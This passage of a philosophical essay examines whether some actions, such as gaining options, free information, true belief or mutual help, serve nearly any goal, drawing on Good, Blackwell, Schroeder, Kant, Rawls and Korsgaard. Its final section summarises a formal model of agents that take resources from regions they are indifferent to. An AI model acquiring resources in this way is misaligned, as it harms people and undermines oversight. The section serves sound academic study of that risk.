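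Agents who don't yet know what they will want can gain even more. Suppose a diner has to book a table for tomorrow, when she will want fish with probability 0.6 and steak with probability 0.4. She gets a utility of 10 from the dish she wants and 4 from the other.

- A fish restaurant is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6.
- A steakhouse is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4.
- A restaurant that serves both is worth 10.

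A diner who already knows she will want fish values a restaurant that also serves other food exactly as much as one that serves only fish. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studies people who never prefer part of a menu to the whole menu, and who may strictly prefer a combined menu to each of the menus that make it up. Kreps proves that we can represent such people as uncertain about their own future tastes.

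Extra options sometimes help every agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. Suppose a machine produces one of three outcomes, each with probability 1/3, and an agent gains a dial that lets it move 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. An agent with utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 can move 0.1 from its worst outcome to its best, which raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.6. An agent with the opposite preferences, whose utilities are 0, −0.5 and −1, can move 0.1 the other way and go from −0.5 to −0.4. Every agent can gain 0.1 times the difference in utility between its best and worst outcomes, so only an agent that values all three equally gains nothing.

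Tarsney proves the general result. If an agent's new set of lotteries extends its old set in every direction, every agent with any preference among the outcomes does strictly better. This means that such agents would also give something up to get the new set. The agent with utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 would accept a risk p of its worst outcome in exchange for the dial as long as

(1 − p) × 0.6 > 0.5,

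which holds whenever p is less than 1/6. If the set grows in only some directions, agents who want to go in other directions gain nothing and wouldn't take any risk for it.

The dial is more like the magic button than the umbrella is, because it is the same device for everybody and helps agents with opposite goals. But it doesn't guarantee that any agent will achieve its goal, and it works only for agents who know which way to turn it.

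### Free information

Learning something before a decision also adds options, because the agent can base its choice on what it learns. In the first section, the woman going for a walk had a utility of 5 if she took her umbrella, 0 if she left it and it rained, and 10 if she left it and it stayed dry. The chance of rain was 0.6. If she can listen to a perfect forecast before leaving, she has four plans to choose from. We can also work out what these plans would be worth to an agent with exactly the opposite utilities.

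| Plan | The walker | Her opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella whatever the forecast | 5 | −5 |
| Leave it whatever the forecast | 4 | −4 |
| Take it only if the forecast is rain | 7 | −7 |
| Take it only if the forecast is dry | 2 | −2 |

Without the forecast, only the top two plans are available, so the walker gets 5 and her opposite gets −4. With the forecast, the walker gets 7 and her opposite gets −2, so both gain 2 from the same broadcast. As Tarsney observes, an agent can't lose any lotteries by receiving free information, since it can always ignore what it has learned.

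I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967, which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, restates. Let e stand for each possible result of an enquiry, and EU(a given e) for the expected utility of act a once the agent has learned e. If the agent decides now, it has to pick one act for all the results:

EU(now) = the largest, over every act a, of the sum over e of P(e) × EU(a given e).

If it learns the result first, it can pick a different act for each:

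EU(later) = the sum, over every result e, of P(e) × the largest EU(a given e) for any act a.

Let b be the best act if the agent decides now. For every result e, the best act given e is at least as good as b given e. Averaging over the results therefore gives EU(later) ≥ EU(now). EU(later) is greater if there is some chance that the result would make another act better than b. Otherwise, the two are equal.

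An imperfect forecast can still be useful. Suppose the forecast is right 80% of the time, on both rainy and dry days. It predicts rain with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the walker then takes her umbrella. If it predicts dry weather, the chance of dry weather is 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, so leaving the umbrella is worth about 7.3. Her expected utility is 0.56 × 5 + 0.44 × 7.27 ≈ 6. If the forecast is right only 55% of the time, the chance of dry weather after a dry forecast is about 0.45. Leaving the umbrella is then worth only 4.5, so she takes it whatever the forecast and gains nothing from checking.

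The walker will put the chance of rain at about 0.86 if the 80%-accurate forecast predicts rain, and at about 0.27 if it predicts no rain. These average to 0.6, her current estimate, when weighted by how likely she is to hear each prediction. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem requires little more of the learning process than this match between the agent's current estimate and the average of its possible later ones. The agent doesn't have to become certain of anything, or even be able to put what it has observed into words. Skyrms also reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that he never published.

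Although everyone does at least as well with free information as without it, people can disagree about which information is best. A nervous forecaster warns of rain before every rainy day, but also before half of the dry ones. A relaxed forecaster never gives a warning before a dry day, but misses half of the rainy ones. We can compare how much each forecaster helps the walker and the other version of her from the first section, whose utilities are 2, 4 and 8 instead of 0, 5 and 10.

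| Forecaster | Walker with utilities 0, 5, 10 | Walker with utilities 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4.4 |
| Nervous | 6 | 4.8 |
| Relaxed | 5.5 | 5 |
| Perfect | 7 | 5.6 |

The two walkers disagree about the nervous and relaxed forecasters, but both do best with the perfect one, and so would anyone else. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, explains when one source of information is better than another for everyone. One definition of "more informative" is that a decision maker could achieve anything with the better source that they could with the worse one, whatever is at stake. Another is that someone with the better source could imitate the worse one by adding random errors. Given a perfect forecast, we could imitate the nervous forecaster by also announcing rain before a random half of the dry days. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, proves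 that the two definitions agree even when a source has infinitely many possible results. The walkers can disagree about the nervous and relaxed forecasters because neither forecaster can imitate the other.

### When options and information do harm

Both proofs assume that gaining the options or the information has no drawbacks. If listening to the perfect forecast had a side effect that lowered the walker's utility by more than 2 units, such as making her miss her bus, she would do better not to listen. Long menus take time to read, and Gallow adds that having more options than other people can cause resentment and competition. Gallow also notes that an ability with no drawbacks is by definition not a disadvantage, and that the same is true of birthday candles with no drawbacks.

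The agent also has to choose well when the time comes. Suppose a woman on a diet values a salad at 10 and a cake at 3 when she books a table, but knows she has a 0.4 chance of ordering the cake if it is on the menu. A restaurant with only salad is worth 10 to her, while one with both is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's model to cover people like her, who sometimes prefer to commit themselves in advance.

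Skyrms gives two similar examples involving information. A prisoner expects a worm in the brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, and a compulsive loser understands the evidence but always chooses the worst act in light of it. If the walker had either problem, she would take her umbrella only when the forecast was dry. Doing so is worth 2 to her, so she would be better off if she could take the umbrella without listening to the forecast.

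Another assumption is that gaining options or information doesn't change anything else that matters. Skyrms mentions a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When it is time to use the match, Costello says he is sure it is dry because he has already lit it to check. Other people may also react to what an agent gains. Robbers may threaten a shop assistant who has the key to the safe and ignore one who doesn't, so having the key can leave the assistant worse off even though it adds an option.

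Information can leave an agent worse off when a good predictor has anticipated its choice. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a case in which you choose between a black box and a white box. A psychologist has put $1 in whichever box she expects you to take when you have no evidence about where the money is. Someone who has seen inside the boxes hands you a note that names the box with the dollar, and you are 90% confident that the note is true. If you don't read it, you can expect to get the dollar, because you will take the box that the psychologist predicted. If you do read it, you will take the box it names, whose expected value is only $0.90. After reading the note, you can't go back to the box you would have taken without it, because you no longer know which one that was.

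Gallow describes an agent that wants only paperclips but would give up 90 of them to avoid hearing a prediction about its own choice. The agent will soon have the chance to give one paperclip away. A predictor that is never wrong has already given it 100 paperclips if it is going to give the one away, and none otherwise. The agent will hear the prediction before it decides, unless it gives up the 90 paperclips. It follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that one would be most glad to learn one had chosen.

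If the agent hears the prediction, it will keep its paperclip, since giving it away would no longer be evidence of anything good. The predictor will have foreseen this, so the agent gets nothing. If the agent doesn't hear the prediction, it will give the paperclip away, because doing so is evidence that it has received the 100 paperclips, and it will end up with 100 − 1 − 90 = 9. So an agent that takes its own future choices as given will give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. An agent that could make a plan and stick to it would listen to the prediction, give away one paperclip anyway and end up with 99.

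Good's theorem also requires the agent to have exact probabilities and utilities. Some agents don't, such as a person who thinks only that the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.7. *Can free evidence be bad?*, a 2016 paper by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, shows that the theorem doesn't hold for such agents under the plausible theories of how they should decide.

Finally, some agents care about how they reach an outcome, or about what they know. A sailor who wants to cross the ocean with no way of calling for help is worse off with a radio on board, even if she never uses it. Schwarz adapts an example from Bradley and Steele about someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to a reader who doesn't know who the villain is and 3 to one who does, and the biography is worth 6. Learning who the villain is lowers the best available result from 10 to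 6, even though the information is true, takes no time to read and comes from someone with no stake in the reader's choice.

A commenter on Schwarz's post suggested that reading the novel in suspense and reading it after learning the ending are different acts. We could then say that the plot summary was never free, because it removed an option, and the theorem would still hold. But then we can't tell whether information is free for an agent until we know what the agent wants. The sailor's radio raises the same problem for options. Gallow makes the general point that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that an agent's costs are low is already assuming something about its desires.

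## True belief, mutual help and other proposed means to any end

Free information can help agents with opposite goals because each can use it to make a better choice. Mark Schroeder goes further in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), arguing that whatever you want, you have a reason not to be wrong about anything.

Schroeder is one of several philosophers whose arguments require something real that works roughly like the magic button. Sharadin also mentions Kant, John Rawls, Christine Korsgaard, and philosophers who think we should follow the evidence because doing so is useful. They all hope to show that people with different goals share reasons to do things most of us already approve of, such as helping each other.

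### Mary's new shoes

Schroeder bases all reasons for action on desires, so he has to explain how people with different desires could share a moral reason. Susan's reason to go to the lounge was overdetermined, because either of her two desires was enough to give her that reason. Schroeder suggests that some reasons are "massively overdetermined", meaning that virtually any desire would be enough to support them.

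Schroeder's worked example is about belief rather than morality. As Evers reports it, Mary wants a new pair of shoes. If she is wrong about any proposition, that mistake might lead to others, until one of them makes it harder for her to get the shoes. So her desire for shoes gives her a reason to believe any given proposition only if it is true.

Suppose Mary wants to buy shoes and is wrong about which king built the local bridge. Her guidebook names a different king, so she decides that the book is unreliable and ignores its map, which shows the only shoe shop in town. If she had wanted to see the cathedral instead, the same mistake could have kept her from finding it. Mary can avoid the mistake by having no opinion about the bridge. Her desire therefore gives her a reason not to believe falsehoods, but not necessarily a reason to learn more truths.

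The argument needs two further ideas, which Schroeder (2007) defends separately in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*. One is that a desire can explain why someone has a reason without being part of that reason. If Mary's desire for shoes were part of her reason, nobody else could have the same reason. Schroeder points out that someone has to meet certain conditions to be president of the United States, but those conditions aren't parts of the president. Similarly, everyone can have the same reason to press the magic button, namely that it achieves one of the presser's goals, while each person's own desires explain why that is a reason for them.

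The other idea is that an action can promote a desire even if it gives only a tiny chance of satisfying it. Suppose you are driving home and want to arrive by six. One road will get you there in time but is ugly. A second is pretty and gives you a 50% chance of arriving in time. A third is just as pretty but will certainly make you late. If you care enough about the view, you might sensibly take the second road, but you should never take the third. Since the two are equally pretty, the second road's advantage over the third must come from your wish to be home by six. It would keep this advantage even if the chance were only 1%.

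Schroeder concludes that even a very small chance is enough to give you a reason. Someone who thinks that promotion is always comparative could reply that you have a reason only to take the second road rather than the third. But if Schroeder is right, it is easier to believe that acting morally slightly promotes nearly any desire.

Gregory (2011), in *Slaves of the Passions?*, describes how wanting a comfortable journey to work could give a man a reason not to murder anyone. It might rain, and any friend he makes might offer him a lift, but murderers find it harder to make friends. We could probably make a similar argument about most things that people want, but it would depend on facts about human life, such as that friends do each other favours and people avoid murderers. It would not apply to an agent that needed nobody's company or help.

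### Beliefs that make no difference

Evers doubts that we can tell such a story about every proposition. Suppose that Mary is exactly as likely to get her shoes if she believes some highly abstract truth of metaphysics as if she doesn't. Then believing it doesn't make her more likely to get them than her only alternative, which is not believing it.

This doesn't quite answer Schroeder's claim, because Mary can obey the rule "believe it only if it is true" without believing the truth in question. But we can make the same objection with a false belief. If Mary has a 0.9 chance of getting her shoes whether or not she holds some false belief about the nature of numbers, wanting shoes gives her no reason to avoid that belief. Evers thinks the same applies to helping Katie, because most of the things people want, such as ice cream or a visit to their parents, have so little to do with Katie that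 helping her won't make them more likely.

Schroeder could answer that the two probabilities are never exactly equal, because in a complicated world every belief has some effect. But a true belief might make success less likely. McPherson imagines a man who is looking for his keys, which are in the kitchen, and who wrongly believes that Amy has them. If the man also wrongly believes that Amy is in the kitchen, he will go there and find the keys, which he wouldn't do if he knew that she was far away. The second false belief is useful because he already has the first, and with enough imagination we could invent a case like this for any proposition.

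### If everyone has a reason for everything

McPherson concludes that Schroeder's standard for promotion is far too loose and warns that it leads to an "explosion" of reasons. There is some chance that being right about a proposition will help Mary get her shoes, and some chance that being wrong about it will. If any chance is enough, she has a reason to believe it only if it is true and another to believe it only if it is false. Similarly, if Katie's need gives everyone a reason to help her, it seems to give everyone a reason to harm her too.

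It makes little difference what we mean by a chance. If chances are an agent's degrees of belief, a standard view is that the agent should give zero probability only to logical falsehoods. If they are objective, McPherson says, almost any action has a tiny chance of achieving almost any goal through some quantum miracle.

One way to prevent the explosion is to count only an action's overall effect on the probability of the goal. Suppose Mary's mistake about the bridge has a 3 in 1,000 chance of preventing her from getting shoes, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading her to shoes she would otherwise have missed. Overall, the mistake lowers her chance of getting shoes by 0.002, so her desire for shoes gives her a reason to avoid the mistake and no reason to make it. But a mistake about a different proposition, or a mistake by the man who lost his keys, might make the goal more likely overall.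 So this approach doesn't guarantee that everyone has a reason to avoid every false belief.

The magic button doesn't raise this problem. Pressing it achieves the agent's goal and leaving it alone normally doesn't, so we can explain why everyone has a reason to press it without implying that everyone also has a reason to leave it alone. McPherson asks for an account of moral reasons that is similarly selective, explains why its standard for promotion is the right one, and supports something close to ordinary morality. McPherson thinks this is hopeless because promotion works the same way for every goal and action. It would be a remarkable coincidence if loosening the standard gave us reasons to help people without giving us equally good reasons to hurt them.

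Gregory objects that Schroeder's account also produces too many reasons for the same action. On this account, a fact is a reason for an action if it is part of what explains why the action promotes a desire. Friends can help the man get to work comfortably partly because cars are dry inside and partly because the government maintains the road, so each of these facts is a reason for him to make friends. Calling them very weak reasons doesn't answer the objection, because Gregory's complaint is that they aren't relevant in a way that would give them any weight.

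### Whether stronger desires give stronger reasons

Even if everyone has some reason not to murder, that reason may be outweighed if it is tiny. Suppose, as proportionalists hold, that a reason's weight is the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the action raises the probability of satisfying it. If not murdering someone raises the probability of satisfying a desire of strength 10 by 0.001, the reason not to murder has a weight of 0.01. If the murder would raise the probability of satisfying a mild desire of strength 1 by 0.5, the reason to commit it has a weight of 0.5, fifty times as great.

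Schroeder therefore rejects proportionalism. On Schroeder's view, a weightier reason is one we *ought* to give more weight when deciding what to do, and how strongly we want something doesn't settle how much weight we ought to give a reason.

Schroeder supports this with an example about evidence. You see Tom Grabit leave the library and take a book from under his shirt, which is a good reason to believe that he stole it. Then you learn that he has an identical twin, Tim. You should now give less weight to what you saw, though Tom may still be the thief. You should give it less still if there is a third identical brother, Tam. If their mother says that Tim is in Bangkok, you have a reason to worry less about Tim, unless she is a notorious liar. The weight of your original reason depends on other reasons for giving it more or less weight, and the weight of those reasons may depend on others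 still. Schroeder thinks this chain of reasons eventually ends.

Rejecting proportionalism also helps with cases where people want terrible or ridiculous things. Schroeder's Aunt Margaret wants above all to recreate a picture from a Martha Stewart catalogue on Mars. Nobody is going to take her there, so she would have to build a spacecraft in her backyard. A proportionalist who bases all reasons on desires must say she ought to start building it. Schroeder says only that she has a reason to, which may be a very poor one.

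It still sounds wrong to say that Aunt Margaret has any reason to build a spacecraft. Schroeder's explanation is that we usually mention reasons only when they are worth considering. For example, it sounds mad to say that you have a reason to eat your car. The claim sounds less mad once you hear that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron, and when Schroeder adds that this is about as bad as a reason can be, it sounds less mad still.

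This explains how a reason can be weaker than the desire behind it, but Schroeder also needs moral reasons to be strong for people who would rather ignore them. Ryan can't stand Katie, so he seems to have a reason to give less weight to her need for help. According to Evers, Schroeder answers in the book that this is the wrong kind of reason. The reasons that determine whether a chess move is correct are ones people have just because they are playing chess. Similarly, Schroeder argues, the only reasons that determine how much weight a consideration should get are ones people have just because they are deliberating. Every agent deliberates, so every agent must share these reasons. Not everyone dislikes Katie, so Ryan's dislike doesn't affect how much weight her need should get.

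Evers replies with a choice between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. Suppose you like both, but you had chocolate yesterday and enjoy variety. That seems an excellent reason to give your liking for vanilla more weight, although most agents did not have chocolate yesterday. If personal reasons like this can affect how much weight other reasons deserve, we need a better explanation of why Ryan's dislike of Katie cannot do the same.

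The formal version of Schroeder's account may have problems too. *Still waiting for a plausible Humean theory of reasons* (2013) argues that the account's definition of "weightier than" risks being empty, in which case no reason would outweigh any other. It also argues that how reasons compare in general can differ from how much weight we should give them in a particular decision, and that Schroeder's account cannot close this gap.

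### An argument that weight follows promotion

In a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, David Sobel argues that Schroeder can't avoid proportionalism so easily. He relies on Schroeder's own view that an action promotes a desire only if it does better than doing nothing.

Suppose you have a 50% chance of getting what you want. Action A would lower it to 49%, and action B would raise it to 51%. You have a reason to do B and no reason to do A. Some reason always outweighs no reason, so you have more reason to do B, whatever determines the weight of reasons.

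The same applies to any two actions that give you different chances of success. Suppose A gives you a 30% chance and B a 70% chance. If you would have a 50% chance by doing nothing, you have a reason to do B but not A. If you would have a 10% chance by doing nothing, you have a reason to do either, and Schroeder's account in principle allows that you have more reason to do A. Sobel finds it very hard to believe that A could become the better choice just because your chance without either action has fallen, when the chances that A and B give you are the same as before.

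This seems right when only a single desire is at stake. It shows that you always have more reason to take the action with the better chance of satisfying the desire, but a 70% chance needn't give you exactly seven times as much reason as a 10% chance. Even this weaker conclusion is a problem for Schroeder. If how well an action promotes a desire affects the weight of the reason, it is hard to see how a minuscule chance of getting to work in comfort could give anyone a strong reason not to commit murder.

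Sobel makes a similar argument about the strength of desires. Suppose a woman wants to avoid both torture and death but can avoid only one. To explain what she will do, we have to know which she would rather avoid. And if we base reasons on preferences, it is natural to say that she has more reason to pursue what she prefers. Sobel wonders whether philosophers who give up this connection still have any motive for basing reasons on desires. If people have some reason to do almost anything, and their desires don't affect how strong those reasons are, their desires give them almost no guidance about what to do.

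### Schroeder's retreat

In *Reply to Shafer-Landau, McPherson, and Dancy*, Schroeder (2010) accepts much of the criticism. Schroeder says the book suggested the very loose standard that McPherson attacks, but denies being committed to it. A standard must be loose enough to explain moral reasons and strict enough to prevent an explosion, and Schroeder admits not knowing whether any standard can do both.

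An explosion of reasons would be especially bad for Schroeder because of his account of weight. The account starts from cases where there are reasons on only one side and builds up the harder comparisons from those. If every agent had a reason to do everything, there would always be reasons on both sides, so the account would have no cases to start from and no reason would outweigh any other.

Schroeder also gives up the idea that virtually any desire can support moral reasons. On the revised view, it is enough if everyone has *some* desire that does. Schroeder also no longer thinks that moral reasons have to apply to every agent. Young children and some animals seem to act for reasons, although they can't appreciate moral ones. So the task is now to explain why all *moral agents* share certain reasons.

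In one possible explanation that Schroeder sketches, moral requirements are things that other people have a reason to expect of us. Anyone who wants to be loved or esteemed, or just not despised, has a reason to meet these expectations. Perhaps a creature with no such desire wouldn't be a moral agent. Schroeder doesn't fully endorse this explanation, and doubts that it could be complete.

Unlike the magic button, the revised proposal supposes that everyone has the same sort of desire, or at least one of a few closely related desires. In the example about Mary, avoiding mistakes was supposed to serve one person's desire for shoes and another's desire to see a cathedral. Schroeder acknowledges that the revised proposal is close to David Velleman's idea that all agents share an aim, although Schroeder's version needs the shared desire only in moral agents. Bostrom's agent that cares only about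 the decimals of pi needn't want anyone's esteem, so the revised proposal gives it no reason to help Katie.

### Following the evidence

The example of the lost keys shows that a particular mistake can be useful, not that being careless about the truth is a good policy. Kornblith (1993), in *Epistemic normativity*, argues that the norms for forming beliefs depend on our desires but apply to everyone. *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* explains that they apply whatever we desire, as long as we use beliefs to weigh costs and benefits. We can't do this well if we are wrong about the consequences of our actions.

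Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors a hundred times. Each time, one door leads to something it wants, and the evidence points to that door 80 times out of 100. If the agent follows the evidence, it gets what it wants 80 times. If it tosses a coin, it can expect to succeed 50 times. An agent with the opposite tastes would also succeed 80 times by using the same evidence to choose the other door. In this respect, following the evidence is one of the closest things we have to an action that helps any agent, since it helps even agents who want opposite things.

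Almost any agent that relies on beliefs to get what it wants has a reason to seek true ones. This group includes far more than human beings, though not creatures that act purely by reflex. There are odd exceptions, such as someone whose only remaining wish is to die believing that the earth is flat.

Thomas Kelly made the best-known objection to this approach in 2003. He argued that what we have reason to believe doesn't seem to depend on our goals in the way it would if reasons for belief were just reasons to do what is useful. If a friend blurts out the villain's name to the crime novel reader mentioned earlier, who doesn't want to know it, the reader has a very good reason to believe it. But believing it serves none of the reader's goals and ruins the book.

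*Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* distinguishes the question of why we should care whether our beliefs generally fit the evidence from the question of how a particular piece of evidence gives us a reason to believe something. Kornblith's argument seems to answer the first much better than the second. A policy that works 80% of the time can still be useless or harmful in a particular case. Even someone whose only goal was to believe as many truths as possible might do better by accepting one falsehood that would lead to many truths later.

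Other philosophers have tried to fill this gap. Sharadin (2018), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence*, argues that two existing attempts to explain why everyone has a reason to believe what the evidence supports fail, and offers a third. Sharadin also mentions a more recent approach based on the aims of groups rather than individuals. A community might need its members to believe what the evidence supports, even if some of them would rather not. But then the reason comes from what the community wants, so this approach doesn't identify an action that serves each agent's own goals.

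Kelly's objection threatens the claim that all reasons for belief are instrumental, but it is much weaker against the claim that almost every agent has an instrumental reason to make a habit of following the evidence. The reader of the crime novel has plenty of other goals, such as catching trains and avoiding poisonous mushrooms, and a habit of ignoring evidence would hinder nearly all of them.

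### Needing other people's help

Kant argued in 1785 that we have a duty to help others, at least sometimes. On a common interpretation, which Sharadin describes, his argument is that our strength and intelligence are limited, so we will sometimes need help, whatever we are trying to do. We therefore all have a reason to want a world where people are disposed to help each other.

This argument applies to beings with limits like ours. A man who wants to be dry and a man who wants to be soaked may both need someone to mend their plumbing, but a being that could do everything for itself wouldn't need help. Because the argument depends on our limits rather than our goals, it covers a huge variety of human goals.

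The main difficulty is that you can want to live in a helpful world without having a reason to help. Suppose the help you will need is worth 10 to you, giving your share makes you worse off by 3, and nobody else's behaviour depends on yours.

| | Others help | Others don't help |
|---|---|---|
| You help | 7 | −3 |
| You don't help | 10 | 0 |

You would rather everyone helped than nobody did, but you do better by not helping, whatever other people do. If your only goals are ones that other people can help you with, you have an instrumental reason to want them to be helpful but none to be helpful yourself. This changes if people refuse to help those who never help anyone, as they often do, but then your reason to help depends on whether they notice.

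Kant asks whether a person could want *everyone* to live by the rule of never helping, rather than what would happen if only that person stopped helping. This avoids the problem in the table because it removes the option of being the only one who doesn't help. But a person could fully understand how to get what they want and still not see why they should choose their actions by asking Kant's question. So at this point the argument needs something besides instrumental reasons.

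Even Kant's question may not persuade someone who is unusually self-sufficient. If you gained only 2 from others' help and still lost 3 by doing your share, you would end up with −1 if everyone helped, and you would prefer a world where nobody did. Kant could reply that nobody can be sure of staying so independent. This is sensible advice for human beings, who may fall ill and will probably grow old, but a very tough and reckless person might accept the risk of needing help later.

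### Things everyone is supposed to want

Rawls needed shared reasons to design a fair society. He asked what principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own place in society or what they value in life. They can't choose the principles that best serve their goals without knowing those goals, but they can ask for what Rawls called primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income. According to Sharadin, Rawls thought that rational and reasonable people would want these things whatever their idea of a good life.

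Primary goods work like the menu of options in the previous section. A person with money and freedom of movement can go to Peru or learn the cello, and nobody has to know in advance which they will choose. Rawls restricted his claim about primary goods to reasonable and rational people who live together and have to share what their society produces. He did not mean it to cover every possible agent.

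Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz objected in 1973 that primary goods are more useful for some ways of life than for others. Nagel argued that they are more useful to people with individual plans to carry out than to people who think a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society. Schwartz gave the example of a socialist who finds fulfilment in work and thinks having more than a modest amount of wealth would be harmful.

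Rawls's partial answer was that nobody has to accept a larger share than they want. Schwartz's socialist could give the extra money away. But this helps only if the problem is the person's own share. Giving everyone more options can also make it harder to achieve a goal that depends on what everyone does. Suppose one villager collects stamps, and another wants to live in a village where everyone works the same land and eats at the same table. If everyone's income doubles, the collector can buy more stamps. The other villager can give away her own money, but she can't stop her neighbours from using theirs to build separate kitchens or move to the city.

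The second villager still has some use for primary goods, since she needs enough to eat and the freedom to persuade her neighbours. A defender of Rawls could therefore say that almost everyone has a reason to want some of these goods. But Rawls used primary goods to compare how well off people are under different social arrangements, and for that it isn't enough that each person has some use for them. If primary goods track the stamp collector's prospects much better than the villager's, the comparison will favour arrangements that suit the collector.

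### Valuing the ability to have goals

According to Sharadin, Korsgaard proposes that anyone rational has an instrumental reason to value being able to have goals, whatever they want. Korsgaard uses this idea to argue that being an agent involves a commitment to morality.

As a claim about what is useful, this is plausible for most agents, but it too has exceptions. Someone halfway through writing a novel will probably never finish it if she loses the ability to want anything. But suppose a man's only goal is to pay for his granddaughter's education, and he has already put the money in a trust nobody can touch. She can get her education even if he stops wanting anything. Agatha, who wants to have no desires, would be better off without that ability.

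Korsgaard needs a stronger claim, which concerns what choosing a goal involves more than what helps to achieve it. When we choose a goal, we treat it as worth pursuing. Korsgaard thinks we can do this only if we regard our own choices as able to make things worth pursuing, so we must already value ourselves as beings who choose. On this version, valuing the capacity is a commitment that all agents are supposed to share because they have goals at all, rather than a means that happens to serve both the novelist's goal and the grandfather's. Agatha would share it too, since she treats getting rid of her desires as worth doing.

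Someone who is indifferent to morality could deny that choosing a goal involves any such commitment. A person can want a cup of coffee without having a view about what makes coffee worth wanting. Even if we grant Korsgaard this step, she still has to show that valuing your own ability to have goals commits you to valuing other people's. The novelist needs her own ability to have goals in order to finish her book. She doesn't need her neighbour's, which may even hinder her if he wants to play the trumpet all night. Korsgaard argues that reasons are public, so if my humanity gives me reasons, yours must give me reasons too. Critics reply that an egoist can consistently accept that everyone has a reason to value their own ability, and still see no reason to value anyone else's.

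## How many goals an action must help

Every proposed means to any end has exceptions. For example, a socialist might have no use for extra wealth. A reason can still be convergent if it has some exceptions. But to say that an action helps with *almost* any goal, we need to know what share of possible goals it helps with, which is hard to determine because there are infinitely many.

### Why we can't just count goals

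Suppose each collector wants to own an exact number of stamps, and a shop sells stamps only in pairs. The shop can help collectors who want 2, 4 or 6 stamps but not those who want 1, 3 or 5, so it seems to serve half of the possible goals. But we can also match every number with its double: 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on. Every possible goal then has its own partner among the goals the shop serves, so in this sense the shop serves as many goals as there are in total.

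If there are infinitely many goals, the share that an action helps depends on the order in which they are listed, and no order is the right one. For example, half of the positive whole numbers are even when listed in their usual order. In the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, every number still appears exactly once, but only a third of the entries are even.

Utility functions raise the same problem. Gallow proves that, given two actions with different effects, infinitely many utility functions favour each one, but we can't infer from this which action more of them favour.

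The usual solution is a measure, which gives each collection of goals a number between 0 and 1 that we can treat as the probability that a randomly drawn goal belongs to it. But there are many ways to draw a goal at random. Suppose an agent can either take a middling prize or toss a fair coin for the best prize or the worst. If the best prize has utility 1, the worst 0 and the middling one u, the agent takes the middling prize when u is more than 1/2. If u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this has probability 1/2. But we could instead draw a number evenly between 0 and 1 and let u be its square. Then u is more than 1/2 only if the number is more than about 0.71, so the probability is about 0.29. If we know nothing about the agent, we can't tell which method to use.

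### One trip or a choice of three

Some results are the same for many different measures. Suppose the left door leads to a trip to Peru, and the right door leads to a choice between trips to Norway, Japan and Kenya. We know nothing about the agent's tastes, so we draw its utility for each of the four trips independently from the same continuous distribution.

Since the distribution is continuous, the probability of a tie is zero. Each trip is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so each has a 1/4 chance. The right door is better unless the favourite is Peru, which gives it a 3/4 probability of being better. With n trips behind the right door, this probability would be n/(n + 1).

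It doesn't matter which continuous distribution we use. The four utilities don't have to be independent, as long as ties have probability zero and the distribution is symmetric across the trips.

The choice of distribution matters once the right door has a cost. Suppose that anyone who opens it has a probability p of ending up with something worth 0, the lowest possible utility, instead of getting to choose a trip. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of three trips is worth 3/4 on average. The probability that Peru is worth less than some number x is just x, so the probability that the right door is better is

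(1 − p) × 3/4.

At p = 1/3 this is 1/2, so a randomly drawn agent is equally likely to choose either door. When there is a risk, the answer depends on how the utilities are drawn.

| How we draw each utility | Right door better, no risk | Right door better, p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| A number spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| The square of such a number, so most trips are poor | 0.75 | 0.53 |
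| The square root of such a number, so most trips are good | 0.75 | 0.19 |

Agents who would dislike most trips will risk more for the chance to choose. So a claim that most agents prefer to have the choice can be fairly independent of the measure, but whether most would accept a given risk for it depends more heavily on the measure.

Even without a risk, the answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we counted Peru as ten trips, one for each hotel the agent could choose, the left door would offer ten outcomes and the right door three. Treating all thirteen alike would reduce the probability that the right door is better to 3/13. This seems wrong, since someone who dislikes Peru will probably dislike it from every hotel. But saying that similar outcomes usually have similar utilities already assumes something about what agents want. We should then also ask how similar Norway, Japan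 and Kenya are, because an agent that valued all three equally would have only a 1/2 chance of preferring the right door.

### Proving something without a measure

We can avoid measuring goals by proving a result about every agent that meets a stated condition. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) does this for agents that can gain resources.

Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent shares out its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources in a region determine which actions the agent can take there, and those actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of a separate utility for the final state of each region:

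U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + ... + Uₙ(sₙ).

An agent is indifferent to a region if its utility for that region is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it produces new resources without using up any that it needs. They prove that an agent indifferent to the region will always take resources from it if the new resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any help from the region.

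The result extends to agents that care a little about the region. Suppose using the region's resources would raise the agent's utility elsewhere from 20 to 26. The agent will then take them if nothing that could happen in the region would change its utility by as much as 6.

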